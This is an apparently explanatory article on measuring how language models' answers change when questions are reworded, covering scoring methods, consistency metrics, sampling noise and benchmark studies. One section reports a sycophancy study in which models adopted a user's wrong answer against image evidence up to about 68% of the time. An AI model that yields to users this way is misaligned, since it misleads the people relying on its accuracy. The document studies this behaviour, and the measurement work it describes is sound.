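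A tester who cannot read all 1,000 rewordings can start with the 120 on which the answer changed, since every false alarm is among them. This misses cases where the system should have changed its answer but didn't. In the example, the system kept its answer on 25 of the invalid rewordings. The correct answer may have stayed the same for some of these, but for others the system may have overlooked a difference that mattered, and the test would have counted its unchanged answer as a pass.

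## Comparing the answers and computing a score

After the checks on meaning, the tester has the valid rewordings and the system's answer to each. A program must then decide which answers count as the same, and a poor matching rule can cause more apparent failures than the rewordings do.

### Deciding whether two answers are the same

A tester can compare the answers with each other or mark each one against a known correct answer. Marking also shows whether a change in wording made the answer better or worse. Four methods are common, and each can be used either way.

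*Exact match* compares strings, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. It suits one-word answers. A softer version counts shared words, but *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it gives "Fifty years" and "50 years" a score of only 0.5. Matching on a single word can also go wrong. In an example from *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer is "yes", but the reply begins with "No" to reject a false claim by the user, then confirms that the cells in an image have wavy, elongated nuclei. The reply is right, but a program that read only the first word would mark it wrong.

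*Option probabilities* are for multiple-choice questions. The program takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, without waiting for the model to write an answer. This always produces a permitted option, though perhaps not the one the model would have written. For example, if the instructions ask for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", the probability of "A" as the next word may mean little.

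*Entailment in both directions* works on answers as it does on rewordings, provided that the program includes the question with each answer, because "No" entails nothing by itself. Researchers use this check to group answers by meaning when they calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. The check can be too strict. "No, because another member has reserved it" entails "No", but "No" does not entail the reason, so the check may treat the two answers as different.

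A *model as judge* takes the question, the correct answer and the reply as input, and outputs whether the reply matches the correct answer. Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this and had three students mark 3,600 of the same replies. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 overall but 0.67 for questions about long stories, on which the students also agreed less with one another.

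Judges also introduce errors. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether replies to risky requests were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. A tester should therefore use the same judge, or the same panel of judges, for every wording of the text.

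### Whether the variation belongs to the model or the scoring

Many studies have reported that a model's accuracy changes sharply with the wording of its instructions. Hua and colleagues argue that much of this variation comes from how the answers are marked. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they marked it using option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge marked the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

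Rankings also became steadier. For the four models whose option probabilities were available, the average rank correlation between templates on the science questions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The method of marking made little difference on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because the usual marking program already recognises equivalent expressions and so misses fewer correct answers. Two older models showed the same pattern as the newer ones, which suggests that the steadier scores come from better marking rather than better models.

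This is good evidence that option probabilities and rigid matching exaggerate the effect of changing a template. It is weaker evidence about rewording a question, because the templates for the science questions changed the instructions and the option labels but not the wording of the question.

Stable totals can also hide changes on individual questions. When the students marked the replies by hand, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but for about one question in four, the template determined whether the model got it right. The average hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out.

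Some differences between answers would probably remain even with better marking. Kang, Baek and colleagues found in *When Format Changes Meaning* that small changes of format led even GPT-4o to different answers, and they traced the differences to unstable representations inside the models. This suggests that the models process the text differently when the format changes, though a model that was only preparing to answer in another format would presumably also differ internally.

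*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions themselves. Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, a small effect of the kind Hua and colleagues would expect. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 5.7 points.

Rewording a request sometimes changes the form of the reply. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five small models from 2025 on five variants of each of 150 requests. Many of the requests called for a bare label or a single choice, but the models often answered reworded versions in conversational prose, which exact-match programs misjudged. About 22% of the replies to these reworded requests contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% used none of the permitted answers. The type of task predicted the problem better than the model did.

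The scoring is only partly responsible for this. If a downstream program expects "yes" or "no", a model that replies with a friendly paragraph has failed, even if the paragraph contains the right information. But failing to follow the format does not show that the model misunderstood the reworded content.

A single badly written prompt can account for most of the variance in scores. Messing tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with four wordings of the instructions. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

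A tester can avoid much of the dispute by recording whether each rewording produces the same answer, a different answer, or no answer in the required form. Someone should read a sample of the last group before deciding how to count it.

### Change rate, accuracy gap and worst-case accuracy

Suppose the library's tester has five yes-or-no questions and writes four rewordings of each. The table shows whether the system answered correctly.

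| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| D | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The *change rate* is the share of rewordings whose answer differs from the answer to the original. Here two of the 20 differ, so the change rate is 10%. The tester can calculate it without knowing the correct answers.

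The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the rewordings. Here it is 60% − 60% = 0, because under the same rewording the system's answer to question C went from right to wrong and its answer to question D went from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the original to the worst-performing change in a group, along with the range from best to worst. Both would also be zero here. In a real test, the worst of several noisy results tends to be low partly by chance, so the drop to the worst change tends to grow with the number of changes tried.

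*Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions that the system answers correctly in every wording. Only A and B qualify, so it is 40%. This is the most useful of the three figures when one wrong answer would do serious harm, but it depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If a system had an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording, its worst-case accuracy would be about 77% with five wordings and 36% with 20. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. Some researchers use the term for accuracy on the worst template, which in this example would be 60%.

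Another, less obvious weakness of the change rate is that it depends on which wording counts as the original, and that choice is often arbitrary. If the tester had written rewording 1 first, the answers to C and D would each have differed on all four other wordings. The same set of answers would then have given a change rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%.

### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, proposed a score called *paraphrastic consistency*, or PC, that treats all wordings equally. PC is the probability that a system's answers to two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong.

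Let θ be the system's accuracy over the wordings of one problem. If the tester picks two wordings independently, the chance that both answers are right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Averaging over all the problems, which E[ ] denotes, gives

PC = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²].

The link to variance takes two steps of algebra. For one problem,

θ² + (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ + 2θ² = 1 − 2θ(1 − θ),

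so, over all the problems,

PC = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, then θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the scores within one problem, and PC is 1 minus twice the average of this variance across problems. This variance also equals the chance that the answer goes from right to wrong between two wordings, and the chance that it goes from wrong to right.

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different values of PC:

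| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern over 100 problems | Right on every wording of 80, wrong on every wording of 20 | Right on 80% of the wordings of each problem |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average of θ(1 − θ) | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| PC | 1 | 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68 |

Model 1 cannot solve 20 of the problems. Model 2 can solve every problem, but only in some wordings. Both models would score about 80% on an ordinary test with one wording per problem, so the test could not distinguish them.

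The PC of 0.68 is the lowest possible for a model with 80% accuracy. In general, a model with overall accuracy A cannot have a PC below 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.82 at 90% accuracy and 0.50 at 50%. A PC of 0.82 is thus the worst possible for a model with 90% accuracy but fairly good for one with 50%. For this reason, Srikanth and colleagues also divide the variance within problems by the total variance, A(1 − A). For a PC of 0.82, this share is 100% at 90% accuracy and 36% at 50%.

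PC compares only whether the answers are correct. This makes no difference when there are only two possible answers. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that answers B to one wording and D to another counts as consistent if the correct answer is A. A tester who cares about such changes should measure agreement between the answers themselves.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the abbreviation differently. Its "PC@k" is the share of answers, across k generated paraphrases, that match the most common answer. If four out of five answers agree, the score is 0.8, whereas the formula above gives 0.68.

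### The ParaNLU experiment

To measure PC, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a collection of 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, 250 from each of four datasets. In three of the datasets, the system reads a new fact and decides whether it makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, the fact that a woman's bowling ball fell into the gutter makes it less likely that she is getting a strike. In the fourth, the system chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

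Three crowdworkers each wrote three paraphrases for every problem. As they typed, the screen showed how much their wording overlapped with the original, which encouraged them to change more of it. The paraphrases only had to preserve the problem's label, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". Srikanth and colleagues tried checking such changes with an entailment model but found it too strict, so one of them checked every paraphrase by hand.

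They tested five kinds of model, from simple word-counting classifiers to RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a small version of GPT-3. None combined high accuracy with high consistency. RoBERTa, the most accurate, had a PC of about 0.9. These models are now several generations old, so the scores say little about current systems, but some of the comparisons are still instructive:

- RoBERTa models that had read more general text before learning the task were both more accurate and more consistent. Consistency rose fastest between one million and 100 million words or word fragments.
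- Training on more examples of the task itself raised accuracy but lowered consistency. Models that had seen 5% of the examples or fewer gave nearly every problem the same answer, which made them highly consistent and right about half the time.
- On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on ones that programs had written. The human versions also differed more from the originals in words and grammar.

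The last result means that a system tested only with generated rewordings may look more consistent than it would with real users. Srikanth and colleagues also looked for hints in the problems that might give away the answer without reasoning. The models were still inconsistent on problems that seemed to have none.

### The bias from having few rewordings

The formula for PC requires the true value of θ, but a tester has to estimate it from a handful of wordings. Suppose a system answers four out of five wordings correctly. Putting θ = 0.8 into the formula gives 0.68. But the five wordings make ten distinct pairs. Both answers are right in six of these pairs, and only one is right in the other four, so the answers agree in only 60% of the pairs.

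The formula gives the higher figure because it also pairs each wording with itself. Of the 25 ordered pairs it counts, five consist of the same answer twice and so agree automatically. Without them, 12 pairs out of 20 agree, which is 60% again. If every problem has n wordings, the tester can correct the score with

corrected PC = (n × PC − 1) / (n − 1).

For the library table, the formula gives 0.872 and the correction lowers it to 0.84. The bias is worst with two wordings. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the formula gives 0.5 even though the only pair of answers disagrees. The bias shrinks as the number of wordings grows. ParaNLU has about eight paraphrases per problem, so the correction would lower a score of 0.90 only to about 0.89.

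### Why identical prompts must be repeated

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the answer may change even if the wording stays the same. This *sampling noise* can be mistaken for a failure to handle rewording.

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ChatGPT's answers change when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%. The reported consistency of 86.8% is the sum of these two figures. The remaining 13.2% received both right and wrong answers, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3.5 a year earlier.

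The model gave mixed answers for 13% of the hypotheses even though the wording stayed the same. A tester who had sent ten rewordings of each hypothesis and seen the same result might have attributed it to the wording. The noise might be higher on other questions, because the model leaned heavily towards "true" and was only 16.4% accurate on hypotheses that the original research had not supported.

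The baseline should use the same number of runs as the test, because more runs give more chances for at least one answer to differ. In the 2025 test, the ten runs did not all agree on 13.2% of the hypotheses. When ten runs split nine to one, 20% of the pairs of runs disagree, and when they split evenly, 56% do. Two runs chosen at random would therefore have disagreed on between 2.6% and 7.3% of all the hypotheses. A change rate based on one original and one rewording should be compared with that range, not with 13.2%.

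### Separating wording from noise

Let p be the probability that the system answers one particular wording correctly, and let θ now be the average of p over the wordings of a problem. The variance of the individual results, R, then has three parts:

Var(R) = Var(θ) + E[variance of p within a problem] + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term reflects differences between problems, the second reflects differences between wordings, and the last reflects differences between repetitions of the same text. If the tester runs each wording only once, the wording and repetition terms merge into E[θ(1 − θ)], which appears in the formula for PC.

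The model with 80% accuracy and a PC of 0.68 might therefore always answer some wordings correctly and always get others wrong, or it might have an 80% chance of being right on every run, whatever the wording. Repeating identical prompts shows which is true. In the first case, repeated runs always agree. In the second, they agree 68% of the time, as often as different wordings do, because the wording has no effect.

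The agreement between runs of identical text, minus the agreement between runs of different wordings, equals twice the variance due to wording. If answers to identical prompts agree 94% of the time and answers to different wordings agree 90% of the time, wording accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points of disagreement and noise for the other 6.

Testers often try to remove the noise by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then picks the most probable piece of text at every step. Messing notes that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, since an option with a probability of 51% is chosen every time. A trivial rewording that lowers the probability to 49% will change the answer. Zero temperature does not guarantee identical answers either. Messing cites a study in which differences in the computing system alone produced standard deviations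 in accuracy of up to nine percentage points.

The size of the noise varies with the task. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance to differences between repeated runs of the same model. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports only about 1% for reasoning tasks, but that figure appears to measure differences in overall score between complete runs. Changes on single questions that cancelled out within a run would probably be part of the quarter of the variance that the study could not explain.

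Romanou and colleagues divided the variance into a part due to the question and a part due to the prompt. The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most models with freely available weights, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper limit. That share also includes the effects of typing errors, stray quotation marks and other changes that go well beyond paraphrase.

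Their results seem to conflict with Messing's. On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to changes in the prompt, against Messing's 2.7%. Apart from the harsher changes they made, they were measuring something else. Their figure describes individual answers, while Messing's describes the uncertainty in the average score. Leaving out the effects of judges and settings, the variance of an average over N questions, V wordings and R repetitions is roughly

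σ²(question)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(question × wording)/(NV) + σ²(repetition)/(NVR).

Here σ²(wording) covers only effects that raise or lower accuracy on all questions together. If a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, the effect belongs to the third term, which becomes very small when N is large. A model can therefore give unstable answers to individual questions and still have a stable average, as the hand-marked replies of Hua and colleagues also showed. Adding questions does not reduce the second term, which shrinks only when more wordings are added.

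How often to repeat prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Messing found that, for estimating average accuracy on MMLU, sending every question three times in one wording left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls on more questions and then on more wordings. But a tester who wants to know whether the wording caused a particular change needs to repeat at least a sample of the prompts.

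Repeating each question may matter more when comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in such comparisons the noise in the models' answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

### Comparing the effect of wording with the effect under study

Even a real effect of wording may be small compared with the effect a researcher wants to measure. Islam and colleagues checked this in a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. They showed models an image and a question, along with a wrong answer from the user. In the five conditions, the user simply stated the answer, called it a belief, expressed great certainty, claimed expertise, or said that everyone agreed. The researchers wrote four wordings for each condition and collected 7,134 replies from five models.

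They compared the variation in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer. The standard deviation was 0.94 between conditions and 0.45 between wordings of the same condition, a ratio of 2.1. An increase of one standard deviation would raise a rate of 50% to about 72% for a change of condition and 61% for a change of wording. The kind of pressure therefore mattered more than its wording, though the wording also had an effect.

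When the user simply stated the wrong answer, models adopted it 47.3% of the time if the message began "It's" and 68.3% of the time if it began "The correct answer is". Each rate comes from roughly 357 replies, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. Averaged over the four wordings, a plain statement had more influence than a claim of expertise, at 60.4% against 46.1%. But a study that used only the "It's" wording and one particular claim of expertise would have found the reverse, with 47.3% for the plain statement and 52.1% for the claim of expertise.

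## What reworded tests have found in language models

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for small edits to a text that should not change a system's answer but did. Their program generated paraphrases, kept those that changed the answer, and turned the edits into general rules, such as replacing "?" with "??". People then discarded any rule that altered the meaning. When asked "How long is the Rhine?" about a passage on the river, one system correctly answered 1,230 km. With a second question mark, it answered "More than 1,050,000", the population of Cologne. The rules caused four times as many mistakes as the faults that human experts had found.

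Two years later the same three researchers and Tongshuang Wu published CheckList, the method behind the test that replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet. CheckList arranges tests in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation or the names of people and places. The columns are invariance tests, directional tests and simple cases with known answers. Testers can see from the empty cells what they have not tried. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. One company's team found new faults in a commercial sentiment program that it had already tested extensively.

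By 2023 language models handled rewording better, but still inconsistently. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues collected 1,126 problems that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and paired each with a paraphrase. The models they tested changed their answers on 8–16% of the problems when the wording changed.

Most of these systems did a single task, learned from labelled examples. Today's language models do all of these tasks from written instructions and make far fewer mistakes, so the early failure rates no longer apply. Language models can also write the rewordings, which lets a tester cover tens of thousands of questions.

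Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded questions from published tests in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), as did Navarro Carranza in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025). In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues altered science problems in several ways. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote new questions that are easy for people and added close variants of each.

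| Study | Models | Questions | Source of the new versions | Check of meaning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34, from 2024 or earlier | About 53,000, with five rewordings each | GPT-4o mini | Indirect; nobody read them all | 15–30% of questions got more than one answer |
| Navarro Carranza | 2 small models | 599, with one rewording each | Whichever model was not answering | Automatic checks of length and form | Accuracy fell by 6–10 points |
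| de Zarzà and colleagues | 7, from 2025 | 19, in eight versions each | Fixed rules and language models | By hand | 27–80% of scores stayed steady |
| Kelly and colleagues | 18, including the newest | 544, in families of four | The research team | Each variant has its own correct answer | The five best models got 85.8% of families entirely right |

### How much accuracy falls

Lunardi and colleagues tested models on six *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. The questions were all multiple choice and covered school science, general knowledge, reading comprehension and everyday common sense. Each model saw six wordings of each question, with the four answer options unchanged.

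On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It chose two different options on most of the rest, three on about 2–5% of all questions, and all four on less than 1%. The researchers always counted the model's highest-probability option as its answer, so sampling noise doesn't explain the changes, although this method can exaggerate instability. Answers varied most on RACE, a set of reading tests from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, perhaps because many of its questions need several steps of inference.

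Rewording the questions lowered scores more often than it raised them, but it is hard to say by how much. Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording of each question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models had an original score above the middle half of their scores on these versions. Five had an original score within that range, and one had an original score below it. The drops may be small, because a model's average on a benchmark with thousands of questions barely changes from one random version to the next. A model could be among the 28 after losing a fraction of a point.

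The models averaged 54% accuracy on both the first and the last rewording. Their published scores on the original questions average about 59% if each benchmark is weighted equally, or about 55% if each question is. The typical loss from rewording could therefore be anywhere between one and five points.

Nobody had checked by hand that the rewordings kept the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the rewordings were sound because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added more rewordings, in any order. This is weak evidence because every extra wording gives a model another chance to change its answer, and rewordings that changed the meaning would also raise the number.

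Telling GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally may also have caused trouble. In the HellaSwag benchmark, the model being tested has to choose the best ending for an unfinished description, so a completed fragment may already include an ending.

Navarro Carranza found larger losses, using school science questions from the two halves of the ARC benchmark:

| Answering model | Questions | Original | Reworded |
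|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so neither could benefit from its own style of writing. But both models are small, and neither rewords text especially carefully. The automatic checks required only that a rewording differ from the original and not be much shorter. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that a few had gained or lost information. Even a few such faults matter in a test this small, because a fall of six points on 300 questions is a net loss of only 18 correct answers.

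In the 2026 results of Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of eight models. These results are probably a better guide to how an ordinary paraphrase now affects average accuracy. Rewording also turned some wrong answers into right ones on the questions that Navarro Carranza used, though the reverse was more common.

### Whether model rankings survive

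People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for this purpose it doesn't matter if every score falls by the same amount. Lunardi and colleagues compared the ranking on the original questions with the ranking on the reworded ones, using Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order and D the number that swap, then, ignoring ties,

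tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, which means that at least 95% of pairs kept their order.

This stability is reassuring when comparing a strong model with a weak one, because the average accuracy of the 34 models ranged from 24% to 87%, and a paraphrase is unlikely to close a gap that large. The top five models scored 87%, 86%, 85%, 84% and 83%. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so up to 28 pairs could swap order with tau still at 0.9, and some of those swaps could easily be at the top. A buyer choosing between the two leading models would learn more from their scores on several wordings than from the stability of the whole ranking.

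Hua and colleagues found that model rankings were far less stable when they scored answers by the probability a model assigned to each option. However, they compared only four models, and they changed the prompt template, not the questions.

### Rewording as a check for memorised questions

A model may do well on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. Developers train models on text from across the web, where many benchmarks are freely available with their answers. A model that has learned to associate the wording of a science question with option C can answer it correctly without knowing any science. Rewording the question keeps the science the same, so a model that relied on the original wording should do worse.

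Navarro Carranza suggests that memorisation may explain part of the 6–10 point loss, but did not check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Faulty rewordings or a general difficulty with unusual phrasing would also lower the score, and the latter could affect even questions that the model had never seen.

A tester can separate memorisation from these other causes by adding new questions, written after the model's training ended. The same writer rewords both sets in the same way. Suppose the results are:

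| Questions | Original | Reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and public | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| New | 84% | 79% | 5 points |

The model cannot have memorised the new questions, so rewording alone lowers its score by about five points. The further three points it loses on the old questions may come from memorisation. The comparison works only if the two sets are similar in subject and difficulty, and it would take thousands of questions to distinguish a three-point difference from chance.

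Lunardi and colleagues ran a similar test using the benchmarks' release dates. More models tended to lose accuracy on the older benchmarks, as expected if the models had memorised them, but the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and was not statistically significant. The test also requires benchmarks that are new to the models, and all six came out between 2017 and 2020, before any of the 34 models.

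Another of their observations is weak evidence against memorised wording as the main cause of the losses. Benchmarks often come with practice questions, which developers may use for training, and separate test questions, which they should not. Answers varied in much the same way on both. If memorised wording were the main cause, rewording might be expected to cause larger losses on the practice questions. The similarity could mean that memorisation matters little, or that the models had seen both sets.

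A small loss doesn't prove that a model is answering from knowledge, either, so the test is more useful for casting doubt on a score than for confirming it. Both studies kept the original wording of the answer options, so a model that remembered the four options could still recognise a reworded question. Reworded copies of a benchmark can also end up in training data, in which case the model may have seen several versions of the question.

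Keeping the questions private is a more direct defence. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, and according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 432 of the 544 remain private and the models have no internet access while they take the test.

### Which changes do the most harm

Users do more than replace one word with another. They mention facts in a different order, leave out details or describe the problem in terms of their own work. De Zarzà and colleagues tested changes like these on 19 problems from physics, economics, biology and other subjects, each of which took several steps to solve. They used seven metamorphic relations that should preserve the solution:

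| Relation | What happens to the problem |
|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Paraphrase | New words and sentence structure |
| Reordering | The same facts in a different order |
| Expansion | Extra explanation that the solution doesn't need |
| Contraction | Only the essential information remains |
| Academic setting | The problem becomes an exam question or exercise |
| Business setting | The problem becomes a task at work |

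The study also included an eighth, "contrastive" version as a control. It compared the problem with another scenario or mentioned a common misconception, so it did not strictly preserve the meaning. Although the study is about *agents*, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, the models only had to write out their solutions.

The researchers did not mark the final answers right or wrong. They turned each solution into an embedding and measured its cosine similarity to a reference solution. If s is the model's solution to the original problem, s′ its solution to the altered one, and s* the reference, the change in score is

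Δ = cos(s′, s*) − cos(s, s*),

where each symbol now stands for the embedding. They counted a result as stable if Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05.

Scoring a solution by its similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute for marking it. If the reference concludes that a ball lands after two seconds, a solution that follows the same steps in similar words but ends with "three seconds" may score higher than a correct solution that takes another route. The 27–80% of results that stayed stable are therefore not a share of correct or consistent answers. The percentages also match counts out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions), so they appear to include both the unchanged problems and the contrastive control.

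The contrastive version lowered the average score of every model, by between 0.088 and 0.449. Reordering the facts also lowered some models' scores, by an average of 0.171 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.270 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. The academic and business settings barely changed most models' scores. Extra explanation sometimes raised the Qwen3 models' scores slightly but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models.

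Some of these differences may come from the scoring. A model that reads about a second scenario may sensibly discuss it, which makes its solution less like the reference even if the answer is right. Each model also solved each version only once, with some randomness in its replies, so part of every difference is sampling noise. The researchers limited replies to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), which may have cut off some solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models, because these models often reason at length before they answer.

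The effect of reordering is still worth following up. Reordering is one of the safest changes to test because the order of independent facts doesn't affect the solution, and a program can shuffle them without changing a word. The exception is when a sentence refers back to the one before it with a term like "it" or "the latter".

Across the studies, the rewordings that seem to hurt performance most also tend to be the ones most likely to change the meaning. The contrastive version was not meant to preserve the meaning fully, and the changes of voice that greatly reduced Gemma 3's accuracy on algebra in Chataigner and colleagues' work often didn't preserve it either. A tester who ranks rewordings by how much they hurt performance may therefore be partly ranking them by how often they change the meaning.

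Outputs can be compared more strictly in mathematics. In *autoformalization*, a model translates a statement in ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check proofs of it. "The sum of two even numbers is even" and "Adding one even number to another always gives an even number" should lead to equivalent formal statements. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested two models on paraphrased problems from competition and university mathematics. Small changes in wording could affect both whether Lean accepted the translation and whether the translation kept the right meaning.

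Those two outcomes need separate checks. Lean will reject a statement with a grammatical error, but it will accept a well-formed statement about odd numbers. To confirm that two translations agree, a tester can try to prove each from the other, which is mutual entailment in its original logical form. A failed attempt doesn't show that they disagree, because the proof may be hard to find. Models have become much better at formal mathematics since this 2025 study, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models translate. Kelly and colleagues mention, for example, formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known in mathematics.

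### Easy questions, repeated and varied

Humanity's First Exam is the most recent of these tests. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues wrote candidate questions in May and June 2026 and tried each one four times on five models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and it was simple, familiar from ordinary life and surprising for a leading model to miss. Because they selected questions that models had failed, a user asking everyday questions should expect a lower failure rate than the one they reported.

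Each original question in Humanity's First Exam has three variants, making 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. Many are therefore not strict rewordings, since changing the mugs in a picture, for example, may change the correct answer. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

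The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they gave 16 correct answers for an average of 85.8% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 16 correct answers for 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models for 18.6%.

Some fall is inevitable, because 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would succeed on

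0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the families. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families.

Astra's results show how concentrated they are. It got 2.2% of single answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families. A family with no wrong answers is a pass, so every wrong answer belongs to a failed family. Within those families, the share of wrong answers was therefore about

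2.2 / 7.6 ≈ 29%,

or between four and five out of 16.

Astra could get roughly that number in at least two ways. It might give four wrong answers by failing one of the four variants every time, which would be a real effect of the variant, or by failing each variant a quarter of the time, which would have nothing to do with the differences between them. The family score combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 97.8% and 92.4% comes from variants and how much from repetition.

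Kelly and colleagues also define a score for four attempts at a single question, which measures only the effect of repetition. The difference between this score and the family score would not isolate the effect of the variants, because a family requires 16 correct answers and a single question only four. A fair comparison would give the model 16 attempts at one question, then four attempts at each of four variants. If the model was less likely to get all 16 right across the variants than on one question, averaged over the choice of that question, the difference would come from the variants.

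Many of the remaining errors have little to do with language. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for another 23%. A model that miscounts the mugs may still have understood the question. Results on the text questions would be better evidence of whether a model understands wording, and the 85.8% is not a substitute for them.

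People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that their average on a single attempt was 90.8%. This can be compared with Astra's 97.8%, which is also for a single attempt. A tired person answering 16 similar questions about mugs might well make at least one mistake.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

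Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent across rewordings, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a model that answers nearly every wording correctly can rarely change its answer. But the result also fits the idea that better models depend less on exact phrasing.

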